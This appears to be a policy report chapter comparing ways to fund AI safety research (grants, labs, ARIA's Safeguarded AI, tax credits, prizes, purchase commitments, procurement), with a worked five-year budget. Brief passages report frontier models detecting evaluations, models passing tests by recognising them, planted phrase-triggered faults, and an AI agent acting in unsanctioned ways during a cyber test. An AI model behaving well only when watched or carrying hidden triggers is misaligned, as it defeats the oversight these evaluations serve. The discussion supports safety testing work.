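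A first award of up to $150,000, for about nine months' work, raised a firm's later patents, weighted by citations, by about 250%. It also raised revenue by 15%, the number of employees by 19% and average pay by about 11%, so the firms didn't spend all of their gains on new staff. Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, had already found that an award raised a firm's chance of later venture capital from 10% to 19%. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, considers it unlikely that grants do this merely by showing investors that experts approve of the firm. The effects were stronger for firms that were short of money.

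A second award of up to $1 million did much less per dollar. It doubled a firm's cited patents but had no clear effect on employment, pay or revenue. Too few firms applied for Howell to compare those near the cutoff, so the result may overstate the benefit if the winners were better firms to begin with. Many of the strongest firms never applied. Almost 40% of first-stage winners skipped the second stage, and a disproportionate number of them had found venture capital, according to NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of her own research.

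A ministry could reasonably conclude that it should make many small first grants and be strict about large renewals. It should also look for new applicants, since each award an energy company had already won reduced the effect of another award on patents by 20%. But this finding may not carry over to AI safety, because it comes from energy companies and patents are a poor measure of progress on alignment. Cohen et al. (2026) report evidence that the energy awards can also stimulate complementary innovation by firms that didn't receive them.

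Competitions take up researchers' time. Howell's interviews suggest that an application can take one or two employees two months. The average competition had 11 applicants and 1.7 awards, so if every applicant spent that long, each award would use 13 to 26 months of staff time. A $150,000 award pays for only nine months of an employee who costs $200,000 a year. A funder can avoid much of this work by asking for two pages first and inviting full proposals only from the best applicants.

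Private grants are an imperfect substitute for public ones. When federal funding for university researchers fell and companies partly replaced it, the researchers became about twice as likely to be named as inventors on a patent, but they published less, especially basic research (NBER). Safety research is most valuable to the public when everyone can use it, so a ministry that relies on company donations should secure the right to publish.

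### Government laboratories

A government laboratory receives a yearly budget and employs its own researchers. The legislature has to define the laboratory's mission but doesn't have to specify results in advance, and taxpayers bear the whole risk. For AI safety, the main advantage is access, because a company may show officials with security clearances an unreleased model that it would never show to a university that also works with its rivals.

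A new laboratory may take years to staff, but it can then start an urgent test within days. It has to pay its staff whether they are busy or not. Suppose it employs 100 people at $350,000 each, or $35 million a year. If outside firms charge $500,000 per test, the laboratory is cheaper only if it runs more than 70 tests a year.

Howell's method for evaluating grants can't be used on a laboratory, because a country usually has only one laboratory for a task and no narrowly rejected applicants to compare it with. The instruments also overlap, as when Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project's grants alongside its own tests. Its scientists mentor the grant holders, but it is too early to say whether this improves the research.

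### Programmes run by expert managers

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) hires technical experts as managers for a few years and gives each a large budget and a difficult goal. The manager funds several teams, compares their progress and moves money between them. Taxpayers again bear the risk, but the manager can stop a failing project early. The agency has to define the goal in advance, but not how to reach it.

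HACMS, a DARPA programme, funded software mathematically proven to meet a stated specification. Skilled attackers then tried to break into real vehicles that used the software, including a manned helicopter. The verified components withstood the attacks, according to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British programme that builds on this work. The method's weakness was that proofs took far more effort as systems grew.

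#### What ARIA's programme has delivered

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Britain's version of DARPA, began its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in mid-2024 and should finish it in late 2027. The original plan had three parts. Mathematicians and programmers would build tools for describing a system and proving it safe, another group would train AI to use those tools, and further teams would try the results in fields such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA set aside £18 million for the AI training and planned to give it to a single non-profit. It first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

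In November 2025 ARIA cancelled this competition shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, who directed the programme, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the abilities that ARIA was about to pay for, and he would probably have chosen no winner. The decision took one conversation with two colleagues and a call to the chief executive. ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. It later cancelled a second round of trials in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity.

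ARIA's cancellation shows what expert managers can do that a grant committee usually can't. A committee would probably have awarded the £18 million, and the winner might have spent two years building something that companies were about to release. But several teams had worked for months on proposals that ARIA never judged. If managers often cancel competitions this late, good teams will hesitate to enter them.

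The programme has so far produced more groundwork than finished products. One team interviewed over 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of them, and is now testing tools with companies, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. A call for cybersecurity projects closed on 1 July 2026, but ARIA has not yet announced the winners. It has since opened another call for security software with machine-checked proofs. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack what they build.

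The programme's purpose has also changed. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that it originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified safeguards. She now thinks such agreement is unlikely to come in time, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient. Its tools may still help people check what AI produces, but some of the £59 million falls outside the narrow definition of AI safety research, because a verified firewall protects a power station without making the attacker's AI any safer.

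### R&D tax credits

With a tax credit, a company chooses and pays for its own research, then claims part of the cost back from the government whether or not the research succeeds. The company bears the rest of the risk. Officials don't have to choose projects, but the law has to define which spending qualifies.

*Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2020) studies a British reform of August 2008 that let some larger companies claim the more generous research tax deduction for small and medium-sized firms. The limit on a company's assets, for example, rose from €43 million to €86 million. For every £1 million spent on research, a profitable company that qualified could deduct £1.75 million from its profit, while one that did not could deduct £1.3 million. At the 28% tax rate of the time, the research cost the qualifying company £510,000 after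 tax, about a fifth less than the £636,000 it cost the other.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared companies whose assets in 2007 were above or below the €86 million limit. They used that year because most companies did not yet have a reason to adjust their assets. Below the limit, research spending more than doubled and patents rose by about 60%. They estimate that from 2006 to 2011 the whole scheme generated roughly $2 of private research for each $1 it cost taxpayers. In the published version, *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (2023), Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues found that the effects lasted up to seven years and also reached companies with similar technology.

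The large response came from companies that were short of cash. A ministry can't expect the same from a developer that plans to spend $50 billion a year on compute. A tax credit is more promising for small firms that audit AI systems or protect them from intruders, especially if the government pays cash to firms with no taxable profit, as the British scheme did.

The usual problem with research tax credits is that companies relabel other spending as research. The British tax authority estimated that error and fraud accounted for £759 million of research tax relief in 2022–23, or 9.9% of the cost, according to a National Audit Office report. The accountancy firm Azets reports that the rate fell to 6.4% the next year but was still 11.1% in the scheme for smaller companies. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite a Chinese study in which about 30% of the extra research under a tax incentive was relabelled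 spending. A safety credit would give companies more room to relabel than these schemes do, because eligibility would depend on the purpose of the research as well as on whether the work is research.

A tax credit can also go to investors who don't need it. Most US states offer tax credits to "angel" investors, who put their own money into young companies. The credits raised the number of such investments by about 18% but don't appear to have created jobs or new high-tech firms (NBER). Some of the money went to company insiders and founders' relatives, who would often have invested anyway.

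### Prizes

A prize pays whoever first reaches a published goal, or whoever comes closest by a deadline. The entrants bear the risk, and the organiser has to write rules that still make sense when someone tries to win in an unexpected way.

In March 2004, DARPA offered a $1 million prize to the team whose driverless vehicle finished a long desert course fastest. No vehicle got further than eight miles, so DARPA kept the money. In October 2005 it offered $2 million, and five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. DARPA revealed the exact route only hours before the start so that teams couldn't build a vehicle for that one course.

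The driverless-vehicle contests brought rapid progress for little public money, but it's unclear how much of that progress the prizes caused, because teams also had sponsors and wanted the publicity. A vehicle that could cross an empty desert was still far from a safe taxi, and companies needed well over another decade to offer driverless rides to the public. Similarly, a team could win an AI safety prize and still be far from solving the practical problem.

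Prizes favour entrants who can afford to lose. A university group may have the best idea but no way to pay its staff for two years. Entrants may also keep their results secret and so repeat each other's failed experiments. An organiser can reduce both problems by giving small grants to promising entrants and offering prizes for intermediate steps, if the winners of those prizes have to publish their methods.

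### Advance purchase commitments

An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't yet exist or that companies make too little of. It helps when a company fears that buyers will force down the price after it has invested, a risk economists call the hold-up problem.

Suppose a company could develop an audit tool for £10 million and then run each audit for £10,000. Once the company has spent the £10 million, a regulator that is the only buyer can offer little more than £10,000 per audit, and the company will accept because the development money is already gone. A company that foresees this won't build the tool. If the regulator makes a binding promise to pay £50,000 for each of the first 250 audits, the company recovers its £10 million. The regulator pays nothing if the tool doesn't work.

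#### The pneumococcal vaccine

In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Companies bid for ten-year contracts to supply the vaccine for at most $3.50 a dose. Each company also received a share of the $1.5 billion, paid as a supplement on its early sales, equal to the share of the expected yearly need it promised to supply. A company that promised 30 million of the 200 million doses needed each year secured 15%, or $225 million.

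It was important that the money depended on how much a company promised to supply. If the fund had only added a few dollars to each dose, a company with no rival could have built a small factory and collected the whole sum over a longer time. An AI audit firm could do the same under a badly designed commitment by hiring few auditors and letting developers wait.

By 2018 the pneumococcal vaccine reached nearly half of the children in the eligible countries. Kremer and colleagues compare it with a rotavirus vaccine that Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, supported without a purchase commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in these countries caught up with the worldwide rate almost five years faster. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. Kremer and colleagues helped to design the commitment, and they acknowledge that nobody knows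 what would have happened without it. Gavi spent $3.3 billion of its own on pneumococcal vaccines between 2009 and 2020, on top of the $1.5 billion commitment.

The final evaluation, published by Gavi, also found that supply and vaccination rose, but it found no evidence that the commitment sped up research on new vaccines. Suitable vaccines were already in late trials when the donors made their pledge, and only one more reached the programme, in 2019. Supplies were short for the first three or four years, demand forecasts were too optimistic, and manufacturers competed less on price than the designers had expected.

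This case supports purchase commitments for tools that nearly work and that many people will need, but it gives little support for using them to bring about a distant breakthrough. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) also finds that the best design depends heavily on how far a product has developed.

A low price saves money but may lead companies to refuse the offer. According to the 2020 calculation, offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk of refusal, although that figure depends on how else the donors would use the savings. A ministry should also expect lobbying. Companies with a nearly finished product have the most reason to influence the rules and may ask for specifications that exclude their rivals.

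### Procurement

Procurement means buying something the government itself will use. The supplier bears the risk of unexpected costs under a fixed-price contract, while taxpayers bear it if the contract covers whatever the supplier spends. An existing product may arrive within months, but a new one can take years.

Officials usually specify exactly what they want, and this can be a mistake. The US Air Force holds research competitions for small firms about every four months. Under one narrow topic, it sought a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. After 2018 the Air Force also ran an open competition, in which firms could propose anything they thought it would need. Howell and her co-authors compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost in both kinds of competition. Winning an open award made the military more likely to adopt a firm's technology and brought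 more patents and venture capital, while winning a narrow one had no measurable effect on any of these outcomes.

The open competition attracted younger firms with fewer defence contracts, which explains part of the difference. But even among firms that had applied to both kinds of competition, open awards did more. A ministry that wants to protect AI models from theft should therefore probably describe the attacks that a system must withstand and let suppliers decide how to build it.

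#### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, combined large purchases with push funding. The government launched it in May 2020 and placed orders worth $29.2 billion. It promised Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses if the company's vaccine worked. Push funding let companies expand production before they knew their trial results, which moved much of the risk to taxpayers. Americans received the first authorised vaccines in December, seven months after the launch.

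The programme is weaker evidence for purchase orders than it first appears. Companies already knew demand would be enormous, and decades of public research had produced methods they could use at once. Regulators also had an accepted way to test whether a vaccine worked. AI safety has no such test for many of its most important problems, so a government couldn't expect a $29 billion order for "aligned AI" to have a similar effect.

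### Results that a government can safely pay for

Pull funding, such as prizes and purchase commitments, works only if the government can verify the result and entrants can't easily fake it. Even a fairly accurate test can fail when many people try to pass it. Suppose a test passes 5% of worthless entries. If 20 worthless entries compete, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Requiring entries to pass a second, independent test with the same error rate reduces this to about 5%. The risk is greater if entrants can see the tests and adjust their work to them.

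Some security work meets this standard well. A ministry can put a secret file on a protected server and offer a reward to anyone who obtains it. Only an intruder is likely to have the file, so the judges need no theory of security. If nobody claims the reward, that is also some evidence that the server is secure, provided the reward was large enough to attract skilled attackers.

Machine-checked proofs are also suitable. A small, trusted program can check a proof with far less work than people or AI need to find it, and the proof covers every case in the specification rather than a sample of them. Dalrymple argues that this makes proofs much harder for an AI system to cheat on than ordinary software tests. The weak point is the specification, since a firewall can be proven to meet its specification and still allow an attack that its designers forgot to rule out.

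Prizes partly suit testing tools. A ministry could train a model with a known fault, such as giving bad advice whenever a certain phrase appears, and pay teams that find the fault without being told about it. The judges would know the right answer and could use a new fault for each round. But a method that finds planted faults may miss those that arise by accident, so the ministry should treat a win as a reason for further research before it orders audits in large numbers.

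Prizes are poorly suited to open alignment questions. Like a safety certificate, a prize could reward a model that behaves well only because it recognises the test. Grants and laboratories suit these questions better because they can fund research showing that a popular method doesn't work. That result may save other researchers years of effort, but prizes rarely reward it.

### An American proposal for mixing instruments

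In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) recommends choosing each instrument by the maturity of the technology. The National Science Foundation would make small, fast grants for basic questions. Kraprayoon reports that more than 10% of projects in an earlier programme of this kind were linked to transformative results, though the figure depends on how strictly "transformative" is defined. DARPA would take on riskier engineering. Purchase commitments would come last, for problems with clear technical milestones, such as securing the large clusters that train AI models.

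The memo also proposes a consortium of government, universities and AI companies, led by DARPA and the NSF. Companies would provide compute and access to their models. They would keep the commercial rights to the results, which the government could use for its own purposes. These terms might persuade companies to join, but they could also prevent other developers from using a new safety method. As an alternative, Kraprayoon mentions a patent pool, which would spread the benefits further by letting companies license all the patents through a single agreement.

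A fellowship would pay young researchers and recruit others to run the fast grants for fixed terms. Including its grant budget, it would cost about $40 million a year, four times the recent appropriation for the American testing centre, though it could start as a pilot for $5 million to $10 million. Kraprayoon suggests that agencies could begin by moving 5–10% of their existing AI research money to security and assurance. That would be $165 million to $330 million of the roughly $3.3 billion the US government invested in non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. The plan has no results yet, but its order makes sense because early grants can show which results are worth buying. A ministry that promises to buy results too soon may lock in a bad test.

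The table applies the evidence from these cases to safety work. The matches and speeds are judgments, because nobody has compared all seven instruments on the same problem.

| Instrument | Safety work it fits | Speed | Usual way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Open alignment questions; early ideas for tests | Often six months or more to make an award, then one to several years | Large sums go to repeat winners who gain little from them |
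| Government laboratory | Confidential tests of new models; shared standards | Years to build, then days to start a task | Companies hire away the staff, or the yearly budget falls |
| Programme run by an expert manager | Difficult engineering goals with several possible routes | Three to five years, with changes of course in weeks | The manager backs the wrong approach, or outside progress overtakes it |
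| R&D tax credit | Routine security and reliability work at small firms | One to two years after the law passes | Companies relabel other spending or claim for work they would have done anyway |
| Prize | Breaking into a protected system; finding planted faults; proving that software meets a specification | One to three years | Entrants meet the rules without solving the problem |
| Advance purchase commitment | Nearly finished tools that many users need, such as standard audits | About three years to arrange, then up to a decade of purchases | The specification or the demand forecast is wrong, and distant research gains little |
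| Procurement | Tools that the government will use itself, such as secure servers and monitoring software | Months for existing products, years for new ones | Narrow specifications attract the usual suppliers and shut out better ideas |

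## Writing a five-year budget and revising it

An invented country has 60 million people and a GDP of $3 trillion. Its government spends $50 million a year on AI safety research. This pays for 100 researchers at $350,000 each, some of them in a small government laboratory, and leaves $15 million for compute and everything else. The science ministry has to write a five-year budget in constant prices.

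### Choosing the total

The ministry can't set the total from Jones's model, whose results range from zero to a large share of GDP. Instead, it adds up what the field could use. If the number of researchers grows by 30% a year to 371 in the fifth year, they will cost $412 million over the five years. Compute at $200,000 per researcher per year adds $235 million. Engineers, training, purchases, evaluation and a reserve bring the total to $900 million, an average of $180 million a year, or 0.006% of GDP.

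Five more years at the present level would cost $250 million, so the break-even test applies to the extra $650 million the legislature is considering. At $6 million per life, the American figure adjusted for the country's lower income, the increase has to prevent about 108 deaths or cut the risk of everyone dying by 1.8 in a million. If the world now spends $150 million a year, the increase would cut that risk by about 0.75 in a million on Jones's baseline curve and about 60 in a million on his first estimate. It also breaks even if it lowers the chance of a single $6.5 billion accident by ten percentage points.

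The ministry should commit to the first two years of the budget and treat the other three as a plan. Committing to all five risks fixing budgets before anyone understands the costs. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, did this with some projects, according to the National Audit Office's *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026). The funder spent £46 million of a £49 million budget on upgrading a research aircraft and then decided to scrap it. ITPro's *NAO slams mismanaged national cyber security programme* reports that an older British cyber security programme got £1.9 billion without any business case.

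### One total, two plans

The next table divides the $900 million in two ways. The three-year version is for a ministry whose median forecast puts advanced AI about three years away, and the fifteen-year version is for one that expects it in about fifteen.

| Line (five-year total) | Three-year version | Fifteen-year version | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory, staff | $284m | $165m | An existing laboratory can start urgent tests in days |
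| Research grants, staff | $190m | $247m | Grants suit basic questions but take longer to pay off |
| Compute | $215m | $235m | Mostly a difference of timing |
| Engineers from other fields | $70m | $70m | None |
| Training | $21m | $60m | Short courses or doctoral places |
| Prizes and audit purchases | $12m | $50m | A purchase commitment takes about three years to arrange |
| Evaluation | $18m | $18m | None |
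| Reserve | $90m | $55m | An early warning is more likely within five years if AI is close |
| Total | $900m | $900m | |

Spending on people, including engineers and trainees, makes up 63% of the three-year version of the budget and 60% of the fifteen-year version. Compute makes up about a quarter of both. IFP's plan for the American testing centre gives compute a far smaller share, setting it at 8% of staff and overhead costs. Compute's share is larger here because this budget pays for experiments as well as tests and standards.

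The yearly path differs much more.

| Year | Researchers, three-year version | Spending | Researchers, fifteen-year version | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | $183m | 130 | $109m |
| 2 | 225 | $203m | 169 | $133m |
| 3 | 270 | $198m | 220 | $164m |
| 4 | 270 | $158m | 286 | $222m |
| 5 | 270 | $158m | 371 | $272m |

The three-year version spends 65% of the money in the first three years, and the fifteen-year version spends 45%. These shares are close to those in the earlier two-instalment example, which were 63% for Kokotajlo's forecast and 42% for Ord's when later research is 1.5 times as productive.

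The three-year version pays $400,000 per researcher so that it can hire faster than the 30% growth limit. By the end of the third year, it has funded 126 more researcher-years than the fifteen-year version for an extra $76 million, or about $600,000 for each additional researcher-year. That is 1.7 times the normal price. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, short timelines alone justified paying up to about twice the normal price, so the premium is defensible but leaves little room to raise pay further. Staff numbers stay level after the third year, so the new recruits avoid the sudden stop that hurt young scientists after the NIH doubling.

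Experiments on frontier models have been getting more expensive, so the three-year version spends 72% of its compute budget in the first three years. The fifteen-year version can leave more than half of its compute spending until later, when chips should be cheaper.

The engineers' line stays at $14 million a year in both versions. IFP would hire more engineers at the start because, it argues, a set of tests can run for many years before it needs major changes. That may be too optimistic, since frontier models can detect when they are being evaluated with up to 80% accuracy, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

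The reserve has two parts. The first is a stabilisation fund equal to about 5% of staff costs, which is $24 million in the three-year version and $21 million in the fifteen-year version. The rest, $66 million and $34 million respectively, is for a late warning. The earlier example of a reserve, with a 30% chance of a usable warning, fits the three-year version. For the fifteen-year version, a 10% chance is more suitable, and a dollar released without a warning might be worth 90 cents. A reserved dollar is then worth only $1.01, so there is little reason to hold more than a modest sum.

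The three-year version spends its $12 million on prizes for anyone who breaks into a protected server or finds a planted fault. The fifteen-year version spends $2 million a year on such prizes for three years, then $22 million a year on prizes and standard audits. Part of its grant money can also go to an expert manager who looks for AI designs that the market neglects. In the three-year version, such a design would probably arrive too late for developers to switch to it.

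### Rules for changing the plan

The thresholds below are judgments, and a ministry would have to adjust them to its own field. Publishing them before the events happen matters most.

| Event | Threshold | Change | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident or warning | A model crosses a danger threshold, or an AI system causes major harm | Release a quarter of the warning reserve at once, and the rest when an independent team confirms the danger | Agencies stretch the definition; companies hide incidents |
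| Capability rises faster than forecast | Three leading models in a row beat the forecast by a set margin | Move to the three-year path | Forecasters aim low; developers train for the chosen test |
| Capability rises more slowly | Three leading models in a row fall short by the same margin | Stop paying extra for fast hiring | Developers hold back their best models |
| Too many good applicants | More than a third of highly rated proposals go without funding | Raise next year's grants by up to 20% | Reviewers give generous scores |
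| Too few good applicants | Good proposals would use less than 80% of the grant money | Move the rest to training and compute | Officials approve weak proposals to protect their budget |
| Private money makes a line redundant | A company releases an equivalent tool or signs a contract to pay for one | Close the line and move the money | A company makes a promise to end an unwelcome public project |

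An incident should change what the ministry pays for as well as how much it spends. The company responsible has a reason to repair its own model, so public money should go to finding out whether other models have the same fault. Britain's October 2026 Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

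The rule on measured capability has a precedent in Britain's Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple told ARIA that he acted on a trend across the last four or five frontier models. Waiting for several models reduces false alarms. If a forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low each time, three models in a row will beat it by chance one time in eight, and five in a row one time in 32. But five models may take a year or more to appear, which is too long for a ministry that expects advanced AI in three years. Forecast errors also tend to repeat, since a forecaster who underestimated one model will probably underestimate the next.

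Suppose the ministry adopts the fifteen-year version and the capability trigger goes off at the end of the first year. It has spent $109 million and has $791 million left. The first four years of the three-year path cost $742 million, so the ministry can follow that path a year late and have $49 million left over. But it needs $183 million in the second year instead of $133 million.

A legislature that votes money once a year could approve that extra $50 million in advance, to be released only if the trigger is met. Otherwise, the ministry might have to wait many months for the next budget. NIST is normally in this position because its regular funding comes through a yearly appropriations act (House Science Committee (2026)). An agency can move some money without a new law. IFP estimates that about 70% of NIST's main research account, which holds roughly $1.1 billion, is flexible, and that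 the Commerce Department has another fund that typically supplies tens of millions of dollars a year for one-off needs. But taking money from another laboratory antagonizes its directors, who will want it back.

Published triggers for revising the budget also protect a programme from sudden increases. After a frightening incident, a minister may want to triple the grants budget in a month, even though the field can't use the money well. Officials can cite the triggers to argue against this, though a later legislature can still repeal them or decline to fund them.

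The best defence against gaming is measurement by people with no stake in the result. Foreign reviewers can rescore a sample of the proposals without knowing the original scores. The ministry can base the capability trigger on several tests, keep some of them secret, and ask an outside group to publish the forecast. It should close a funding line because of private money only after the company has released the tool or signed a contract, and it should keep enough in reserve to restart the work if the company withdraws.

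Incidents at public laboratories should be another exception, leading to a review but leaving the budget unchanged. If every incident released new money, a testing body would gain from its own accidents. The AI Security Institute, for example, had an incident in which an AI agent behaved in unsanctioned ways during one of the institute's cyber tests. It published a report on the incident, which is good practice, and in October 2026 it described changes to its security and the work that remained.

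### Finding out whether the money bought safety

The ministry has to judge its programme by results it can observe, and the easiest of these to count are the least informative.

Papers are easy to count, and a count shows that researchers are at work, but a field can double its papers by splitting each study in two. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses a somewhat broader measure. It grades countries' safety research in tiers, and the top tier requires institutions, funding, methods and research outputs that connect with one another. A ministry could use the scheme to find a missing part of its programme. But because the scheme grades whether the parts exist, a country could reach the top tier without making a single AI model safer.

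Use by developers is better evidence, if the ministry defines it strictly. A developer that mentions a public test in its documentation may have ignored the result. The ministry should count cases in which a developer repaired a fault, changed its training or delayed a release because of funded work, and ask for the records. A strict definition matters because even people who build safety tests doubt how useful they are. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) draws on interviews with five developers of safety benchmarks, who described a gap between what their benchmarks should do and how much they help in evaluating AI systems in actual use. They had trouble getting different raters to agree, and it was unclear how to make results hold outside the test. Five interviews can't show how common these problems are, but a ministry that funds benchmarks should ask about both problems.

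Independent replication checks whether a result is true. The ministry pays a second team to repeat the work, preferably on a model that the original researchers never used. Britain's science department, DSIT (2026), paid the research institute RAND Europe £348,959, or about $470,000, for a six-month study of risks from AI in critical infrastructure. If a replication cost the same, half of the $18 million evaluation line would pay for 19. The ministry should replicate results that developers or regulators already rely on, since errors in those results do the most harm.

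Comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line, as Howell did for American energy grants, is the only one of these methods that shows what the grants changed. The ministry should follow both groups for several years and have the results judged by evaluators who don't know which teams won grants. If 40% of the teams just below the line use other money to do the work they proposed, about 40% of the grants just above it probably paid for work that would have happened anyway.

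A small programme may have too few applicants to show whether its grants worked. Suppose that over five years 100 teams fall just above the funding line and 100 just below it, and that developers adopt methods from 30% of the funded teams and 20% of the others. The margin of error on that ten-point difference is about twelve points, so the grants may have had no effect. The ministry would need roughly 290 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Several countries could reach this number by pooling their data if they recorded their rankings in the same form. The Alignment Project could start now by tracking its funded projects and the shortlisted ones it turned down.

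The comparison has to begin with the first round of grants, because nobody can reconstruct honest rankings years later. It will miss work that helps funded and unfunded teams equally. If a funded team publishes a good test and the unfunded teams adopt it, the two groups look alike even though the grant succeeded.

### What auditors and reviewers have found

Neither the British nor the American safety institute appears to have had a full public audit in 2025 or 2026. The National Audit Office's *Science and innovation* page lists no recent report devoted to the AI Security Institute. In October 2025, DSIT hired SaferAI, a Paris organisation, to review the institute's risk assessment methods (DSIT, 2025). The contract was worth about £64,000, a small sum beside the institute's annual budget, and DSIT awarded it without a competition because it considered SaferAI the only suitable supplier.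 Such a review is useful, but it covers neither spending nor results.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the institute's accountability as adequate and considers it more open than any voluntary scheme because it publishes evaluations and provides free testing software. The paper also notes that the institute's mandate changed twice in 15 months. Such changes make a programme harder to evaluate because it can't show steady progress towards any one goal.

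*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), an Associated Press news story, is the best recent account of the American centre, CAISI. It reported in November that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Congress had begun asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing. Without the published research, outsiders can't tell whether the centre's money is buying good tests.

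The National Audit Office found that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) underspent its Infrastructure Fund by £81 million, or 18%. Some projects were running late, but for 20 months UKRI let no other project bring its spending forward because it had to stay within its overall budget. Auditors also found that cost-benefit ratios did little to help officials choose between novel projects, whose benefits are hard to value in money, and that a clear statement of purpose was more useful. They recommended more flexibility, including funding in stages. Even so, teams on 58% of the fund's projects expected to achieve their aims without major problems.

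The US Commerce Department's inspector general examined NIST's database of software vulnerabilities. CyberScoop's *Federal audit reveals NIST’s NVD is plagued by poor planning and duplication* reports a backlog of 27,000 unprocessed flaws and work that duplicated another federal programme. CAISI is part of the same agency, and a testing centre could develop a similar backlog if new models arrive faster than its staff can examine them.

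### Early signs of failure

| Failure | First sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Money unspent | Signed contracts are well below plan halfway through the year | Let ready projects draw on later years' money |
| Staff lost to companies | More candidates refuse offers, and senior posts stay empty for longer | Raise pay for the scarcest skills; offer better access to models and compute |
| Relabelled projects | Safety spending jumps, but the people, methods and equipment stay the same | Ask outside reviewers to classify a sample without seeing the titles |
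| Cuts after a change of government | The mandate changes, the top post stays empty, or reports stop | Put the body and its duty to publish into law; sign multi-year contracts |

Unspent money is the easiest failure to see, and officials who fear losing it may approve weak projects in the last month of the year. The accounts then look healthy while the research gets worse. The ministry should look at when it signs contracts as well as at the year-end total. It also has to be willing to stop failing projects. Wonkhe's *The National Audit Office's review of UKRI has lessons for the government* draws the same lesson from an earlier audit of research grants. It recommends that funders gather what they have learned by research area, since they may learn little from a single failed project.

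A public laboratory whose researchers move to AI companies may still have improved safety, if they take its methods with them and the laboratory can replace them. But higher pay won't solve the problem of losing leaders for political reasons. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the Trump administration pushed out one CAISI director after four days over his ties to Anthropic, and that his successor resigned after three months.

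Renaming an AI safety institute is a weak sign that its funding will be cut. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work (DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*), but the institute's funding later rose. The American centre also got a new name and a narrower mission in 2025, and its appropriation stayed the same.

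The parent agency's budget can give an earlier warning. According to NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* (2026), the president's request for 2027 would add $17 million for AI but cut total funding for NIST's laboratory programmes by about 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. Such a cut can take away staff, buildings and equipment that a safety centre shares, even if the centre's own budget grows.

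Legal protection and long budgets both help with some of this. Transformer argues that writing CAISI into law would shield it from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. The British Treasury has agreed to at least £287 million over ten years for a national quantum computing centre, one of only two programmes under the science department whose budgets extend beyond the current spending period. A later government could still cancel the funding, but it would have to do so openly, and researchers could sign longer contracts in the meantime.
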